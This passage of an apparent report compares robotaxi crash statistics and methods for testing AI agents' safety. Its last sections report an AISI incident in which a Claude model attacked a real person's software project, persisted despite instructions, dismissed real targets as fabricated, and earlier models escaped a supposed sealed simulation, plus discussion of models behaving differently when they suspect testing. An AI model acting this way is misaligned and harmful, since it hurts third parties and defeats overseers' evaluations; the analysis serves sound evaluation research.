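Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests another explanation for the city's smaller gap, that the police-reportable test does not work consistently. Local reporting habits would affect the human rate but not Waymo's. Arizona's threshold for a police report is also lower, at $300 of damage compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may raise the human rate in Phoenix.

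Waymo's own figures for San Francisco are much more favourable, with 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Most of the gap between the two analyses comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's analysis and 1.28 in the IIHS data. Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.5 to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also weights the benchmark towards the streets its cars use, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

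Both adjustments are reasonable, since busy city streets are harder to drive on. But Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 is 90% below one benchmark and 48% below the other, and more miles of driving would not resolve which benchmark is the better comparison.

### Why the study could not rank companies

The 159 police-reportable crashes included 50 involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and ten involving Zoox. Neither company published the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. Forty-one of Cruise's crashes happened in driverless operation. Its driverless crash rate would match Waymo's if its cars had driven 32 million miles in that mode, and would be more than six times Waymo's if they had driven five million.

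Crash severity can't substitute for the missing mileage data when comparing companies. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but a company can have a high share of serious crashes just because it has few minor ones. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its miles by month, city, and whether a person was supervising.

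### Tesla's first 14 crashes

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a human safety monitor in each car. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). News reports put the cars' mileage at about 800,000, which gives 17.5 crashes per million miles, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 9.6 to 29.

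An interval for the ratio of two crash rates uses a neat simplification. Suppose Tesla's rate is R times Waymo's, and the companies drove t and u miles. Any one crash from the combined list is then Tesla's with probability

q = Rt/(Rt + u).

The number of Tesla crashes on the list is binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson method gives an interval for q, which can be converted into an interval for the ratio R. Waymo uses this method for its own comparisons. Tesla had 14 crashes and Waymo had 372, so Tesla's share is 3.6%, with an interval from 2.0% to 6.0%. If the two companies had equal crash rates, Tesla's share would be 1.6%. Solving for R gives an estimated crash rate for Tesla of 2.4 times Waymo's, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.0.

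How Tesla compares with Waymo depends on which Waymo record is used. The table below compares Tesla's rate of 17.5 with four versions of Waymo's rate. Headlines such as *Tesla robotaxis 4x–8x worse* compare Tesla with human drivers instead.

| Waymo record | Crashes per million miles | Tesla's rate divided by Waymo's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million miles | 1.3 | 13.7 | 7.1 to 25 |
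| 372 reported crashes in 50 million miles | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| About 50 incidents in 6.34 million miles, Austin only | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| 1,267 reported crashes in 125 million miles | 10.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.9 |

The ratio of 13.7 is meaningless because it compares all of Tesla's reports with only the more serious of Waymo's. The Austin incident count comes from EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers*, and the mileage to September 2025 comes from Fortune (2026). That mileage omits Waymo's driving after September, so Waymo's true Austin rate was probably lower. The count of 1,267 comes from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek and may include duplicates and crashes in supervised testing, which would make Waymo look worse.

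Tesla's mileage is also uncertain. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* estimated about 500,000 miles by November 2025 from a chart in Tesla's earnings report. A later account, quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), gave roughly 700,000 miles and extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January. If the true total were 40% higher than 800,000, the ratio of 2.4 would fall to 1.7 and its interval would include 1.

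Comparisons with human drivers vary just as widely. EVXL lists three benchmarks for human drivers: one crash every 500,000 miles if only police-reported crashes count, every 229,000 by Tesla's own measure, and every 200,000 with an allowance for unreported crashes. Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, which is nearly nine, four, and three and a half times those rates, respectively. But if only 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, its robotaxis had three such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers in Austin.

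### Monitors, reporting rules and routes

Some of the differences between the two services make Tesla look safer than it is. Tesla's monitors can stop a car before it crashes, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often they did. NHTSA also narrowed its reporting rules on 16 June 2025, just before Tesla's launch, so Tesla never had to report some of the trivial contacts that are common in Waymo's earlier record.

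Other differences make Tesla look worse in the comparison. Its early crashes included one in a parking lot, which the IIHS researchers would have excluded. They could not have applied their test to the rest because Tesla had redacted every description.

Tesla began removing monitors in January 2026, but a clean comparison was still not possible. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that a single unsupervised car was operating at a time, in a small part of Austin. In July, The Standard described Tesla's service as often limited to outlying areas. A low crash rate in such areas would be weak evidence of safety on busy city streets.

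It also isn't always clear whether to blame the software or a human operator. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five crashes in which a remote human operator was driving. A rating of Tesla's software should leave these crashes out, but a rating of its taxi service should include them, since passengers face the risk whoever is driving.

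Crashes during testing can also distort the count. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report, covers eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's new Cybercab. Four happened in driverless taxi service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

### Tesla's driverless record

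By the end of September 2026, Motorhead had counted 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles and another 19 in cars with monitors. The driverless rate is about 12 crashes per million miles (interval 8 to 18), which is 1.6 times Waymo's rate for all reported crashes (interval 1.0 to 2.4).

Motorhead describes the crashes as surging in August and September. Tesla's mileage grew faster. It announced 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Those announcements allow a rough rate for each period:

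| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Approximate miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July | 9 | 400,000 | 23 |
| August | 9 | 600,000 | 15 |
| September | 6 | 1,000,000 | 6 |

The numbers are small and the mileage is approximate, but they point to a falling crash rate, not a rising one.

Tesla's own account is more favourable. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI made that claim in July. Federal reports list nine driverless crashes by the end of that month, so the claim depends on what Tesla counts as notable. Even if there had been no crashes in those 380,000 miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the crash rate at 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the human rate in Austin.

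Tesla published its first driverless safety report on 22 October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary, Tesla's cars had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities without an injury or an airbag deployment. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance.

If both figures are right, the record is long enough to show that Tesla's cars injure people less often. Drivers who average nine injury crashes would have none only about once in 8,000 such records. But both figures depend on definitions. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a federal report from September in which a car hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla filed it as a minor injury with hospitalisation.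 And at the rate of police-reported injury crashes in Austin, human drivers would have had about 4.5 injury crashes rather than nine. (The other six cities will differ.)

| Tesla's injury crashes | Compared with 9 expected | Compared with 4.5 expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 67% fewer | At least 33% fewer |
| One | At least 38% fewer | From 99% fewer to 25% more |

One pothole and a different benchmark are enough to turn a clear result into an inconclusive one.

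The number of miles needed to distinguish a robotaxi service's crash rate from the human rate depends mostly on the size of the difference. Human drivers in Austin have 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles. A service that crashed ten times as often would have an 80% chance of being distinguishable from them after about 120,000 miles. For the same chance, a service with twice the human rate would need about 3.4 million miles, and one with a rate 25% higher than the human rate would need about 40 million. A short record can therefore be enough to identify a service that crashes far more often than human drivers, provided that both rates count the same kind of crash.

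The crash data don't yet give a buyer or regulator a good basis for ranking Tesla and Waymo. Tesla has driven too few miles to separate the two on injuries. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Tesla would have about two in its 3.1 million miles, with a 12% chance of none. Tesla looks worse on all reported crashes, but Waymo's figure comes from the older reporting rules and from different streets. Motorhead quotes descriptions from Tesla's reports, so at least some are now public. An independent assessor could make a better comparison by applying the police-reportable test to those crashes and to Waymo's from the same months and cities.

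## Controlled tests as a substitute for a field record

Robotaxi companies drive on different streets under different reporting rules, and adjustment can only partly correct for these differences. In a controlled test, every agent gets the same tasks, so the case mix is equal. The tester knows each agent's exposure from the number of runs and can repeat each task as often as the budget allows. A new version of an agent can complete 200 runs before any customer uses it.

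The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the July 2026 cybersecurity tests that supplied six of Felony Bench's incidents. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of its Claude Mythos 5 model. That is a rate of 21% (95% interval 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent), compared with 1 of 79 runs for the other models. Incident counts alone could not have shown this difference in rates because they omit the number of runs.

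Shared tasks also make comparisons more precise. Suppose agents S and T attempt the same 500 tasks. Both fail on 20 of them, S alone fails on another five, and T alone fails on another 15. Their failure rates are 5% and 7%. If two equally safe agents had done separate sets of tasks, chance would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. But when the tasks are shared, the 20 that both agents failed don't help show which is safer. T had 15 of the other 20 failures, and two equally safe agents would split them that unevenly only 4% of the time.

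Cost limits how much controlled testing is practical. By Kaur's figure, distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% one takes 3,700 prompts per model. Running that many would cost about $1,700 per agent at 45 cents a run, a typical price on one coding test, and $740,000 at $200 a run.

### What a hierarchical model adds to a short test

Because some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies hierarchical models to test results. The levels are repeated attempts, test items, subdomains, domains and AI models, so an AI model's score on one coding test also helps estimate its score on another.

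The framework is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but only one of the three published examples has so few. Four models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, usually about ten times per task at each setting, for a total of 11,650 attempts. GPT-4.5-preview made only 789 of these, fewer than five per task. On most tasks, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, so a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, fitted the results better than a binomial one. In the analysis, more reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks, a difference that a single average would hide.

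The other examples use much larger tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Its average over all the questions is about 78% because most of them tested reasoning, while the hierarchical model estimates its overall performance as midway between its performance in the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues regard the simple average as an overestimate, but the midpoint is right only for a user whose work is half coding and half reasoning.

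The paper also reports that conventional standard errors were much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals, but this compares one standard error with a 95% interval. For the coding score, the conventional 95% interval is 44% to 50%, and the hierarchical one is 44% to 49%. With more than 1,000 questions, the two methods nearly agree, so the case for the hierarchical model depends on short tests and on how it combines domains.

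### Repeated runs and severe violations

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on GAIA and τ-bench, a customer service test, and checks whether each agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.64 if nine in ten succeed, and 0 if half do. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87.

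An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The least accurate agent succeeded on 17% of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency, at 0.80, because repeated failure counts as consistent. A buyer who needs few failures should look at the failure rate first, then use consistency to judge whether rerunning a failed task is likely to help.

The newest models in the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since been superseded. They were more accurate than their predecessors but no more dependable on GAIA. Recent models break rules less often, though severe violations persist, and wrong charges and refunds are still the most common kind. The overall safety score can hide this. The second-ranked agent scores 0.97 for safety overall but only 0.47 on the harm component.

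A test can go wrong even when every agent gets the same tasks, as the tracker's own corrections show. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file stored with the task or on public websites, and they failed every task with a spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Faults like these can change a ranking, since an agent that searches more widely is more likely to find the answers. The Princeton team fixed them and also found that safety scores rose for almost every agent on a set of tasks without grading errors.

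### Choosing a small set of tasks

When a full test is too expensive, the tester has to choose some of its tasks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing them in *Evaluating More with Less*, using ten benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each. They had published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, so they could check each estimate from the chosen tasks against the agent's score on the full test. None of the 14 methods used agents' past results to choose tasks.

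Different strategies were best for estimating a success rate and for finding failures early. Category Partition sorts tasks by features such as type, software project and length, then takes one from each category in turn. With a fifth of the tasks, its estimates had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. Having a language model judge each task's difficulty on several factors, then picking the hardest tasks, was better for finding failures. The table gives median results for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

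| Strategy | Error in success rate | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| Category Partition | 1.8 points | 29 | $47 |
| Hardest tasks, judged on several factors | 25.8 points | 53 | $80 |

An agent fails more often on hard tasks than on the full test, so a sample of hard tasks overstates its failure rate. An operator looking for faults to fix should choose the hard tasks, but a publisher who put that 53% in a table would make the agent look twice as likely to fail as it is.

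Category Partition is not always reliable either. On USACO, a programming contest, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. It takes tasks equally from large and small categories, starting with the longest in each, and on USACO the tasks it chose were harder than average. Random choice is the better default for a published comparison because it did reasonably well on most benchmarks, has no systematic error, and lets the tester calculate a margin of error from the sample.

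These benchmarks are also much harder than most safety tests, with median failure rates of 27% to 77%. Measuring rare failures takes many runs, however cleverly the tasks are chosen. For example, if an agent fails 10 of 500 tasks, a random sample of 100 of those tasks will include none of the failures about one time in ten.

### Weighting tests by expected use

A test can oversample hard tasks and still give a fair estimate if the analyst reweights the results to the buyer's expected mix of work, as in direct standardisation. Software engineers call this mix the operational profile.

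If an agent fails 1 of 100 easy test runs and 11 of 100 hard ones, its overall failure rate is 6%, but a buyer whose work is 90% easy should expect 2%.

But the buyer may not know the exact mix of requests. *More Agents, More Reliable* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by giving each kind of request a range for its share. If m of M logged requests are of one kind, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where a larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With two hard requests in a log of 20 and s = 2, the share of hard requests is between 9% and 18%, and the agent's expected failure rate is between 1.9% and 2.8%. With 20 hard requests in a log of 200 and the same s, the range for the failure rate narrows to between 2.0% and 2.1%.

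The case study tested three models on reading official hazard statements for nine chemical substances. It assumed, rather than measured from a log, that 20% of the work would involve substances with a single statement. For a system in which the models voted, letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range of estimates from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so the limited test evidence added more uncertainty than doubt about use did. The tests also provided less evidence than the number of readings suggested, because each model read the statements for each substance ten times. Across the range of prior assumptions, the best model's estimated failure rate was at most 3.6% when every reading counted separately and at most 34% when each substance counted once.

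Weighting also can't account for work that the test omits. Kumar and colleagues found that the InjecAgent tests cover only three of the 12 attack surfaces in their incident registry, so the other nine have no failure rate to weight.

### A starting estimate for an agent with no field record

Without tests, a new agent starts at the group average, which in the running example counts as one failure in 50 interactions. Test results can move that starting point, but the analyst has to decide how many field interactions a test run is worth. If each run counts as a fraction d of an interaction, f failures in n runs give a starting estimate of

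(1 + d × f)/(50 + d × n).

Suppose the agent has completed 200 test runs with the same mix of work as in the field. At d = 0.1, these runs count as 20 field interactions. With no failures in the test, the starting estimate is 1/70, or 1.4%. The next table shows how much the estimate depends on d and adds an agent with 12 failures.

| The 200 test runs count as | Estimate with no test failures | Estimate with 12 test failures |
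|---|---|---|
| 0 field interactions | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 5.2% |

The discount on test runs can determine the ranking. Agent B has 40 clean field interactions and an estimate of 1.1%. The new agent with a clean test ranks below B if its 200 runs count as 20 interactions, level with B if they count as 40, and well above B if they count in full.

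The discount also determines how quickly field results can outweigh the test. If the new agent fails once in its first ten field interactions, its estimated failure rate rises to 2.5% with the discount. If the test counts in full, the estimate is only 0.8%, so the agent looks more than twice as safe as average despite the failure.

One tenth is only an illustration. A publisher could estimate the discount from agents that have both test and field records, by measuring how much their field rates differ from their test rates. For failure rates around 2%, a typical gap of about three percentage points means the test evidence should count as 20 interactions, and a gap of about one point means it should count as 200. A discount is enough only if field rates are sometimes above and sometimes below test rates. If agents fail three times as often in the field as in the test, the publisher should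 multiply the test rate by three, because a discount would reduce the error without removing it.

### Does a test predict behaviour in use?

The strongest reason to doubt a test is that an agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's July incident gave researchers an unusual chance to examine this. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a software project belonging to a real person who had no part in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

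In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case in simulation, restarting the model just before the harmful act and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real and unrelated to the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 additions, it went ahead in every replay they observed. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. A questionnaire about safe conduct would therefore have been a poor guide to what this model did while working on a task.

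They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a similar act was possible but out of bounds.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the act | Main reason it gave for stopping | Runs in which it stated that its tools' output was fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
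| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 tie for first place, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way. An easier scenario might separate them.

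The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

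More runs of the same test would not settle this. A model might misbehave in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious 99% of the time, its failure rate in testing is 0.6%, the same as for a model that fails in 0.6% of runs whatever it suspects. The difference would appear only in the runs without suspicion, about three in every 300. To identify those runs, the researchers would have to trust that the model's written reasoning reveals its suspicions.

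Awareness of a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools' output was fabricated, so it may have attempted acts that it would avoid if it thought someone could get hurt. But Mythos 5 made a similar claim about a real person in the July incident, often on grounds that the researchers judged invalid. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real.

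AISI also ran its models without the cyber safeguards that general users get. Under this report's definition, the version with safeguards is a different agent, and its failure rate could be much lower even if the underlying model is the same.

Tests can also miss a problem altogether. In four earlier incidents, Claude models reached the open internet from what they had been told was a sealed simulation. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

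This evidence supports discounting clean test runs more heavily than failures, at least for failures that involve a model's intentions. A wrong refund caused by bad arithmetic should depend much less on whether the agent suspects a test. But unequal discounts would put tested agents at a disadvantage, because an agent whose operator avoided testing would keep the group average. A publisher that used unequal discounts would have to require the same test of every agent in the ranking.
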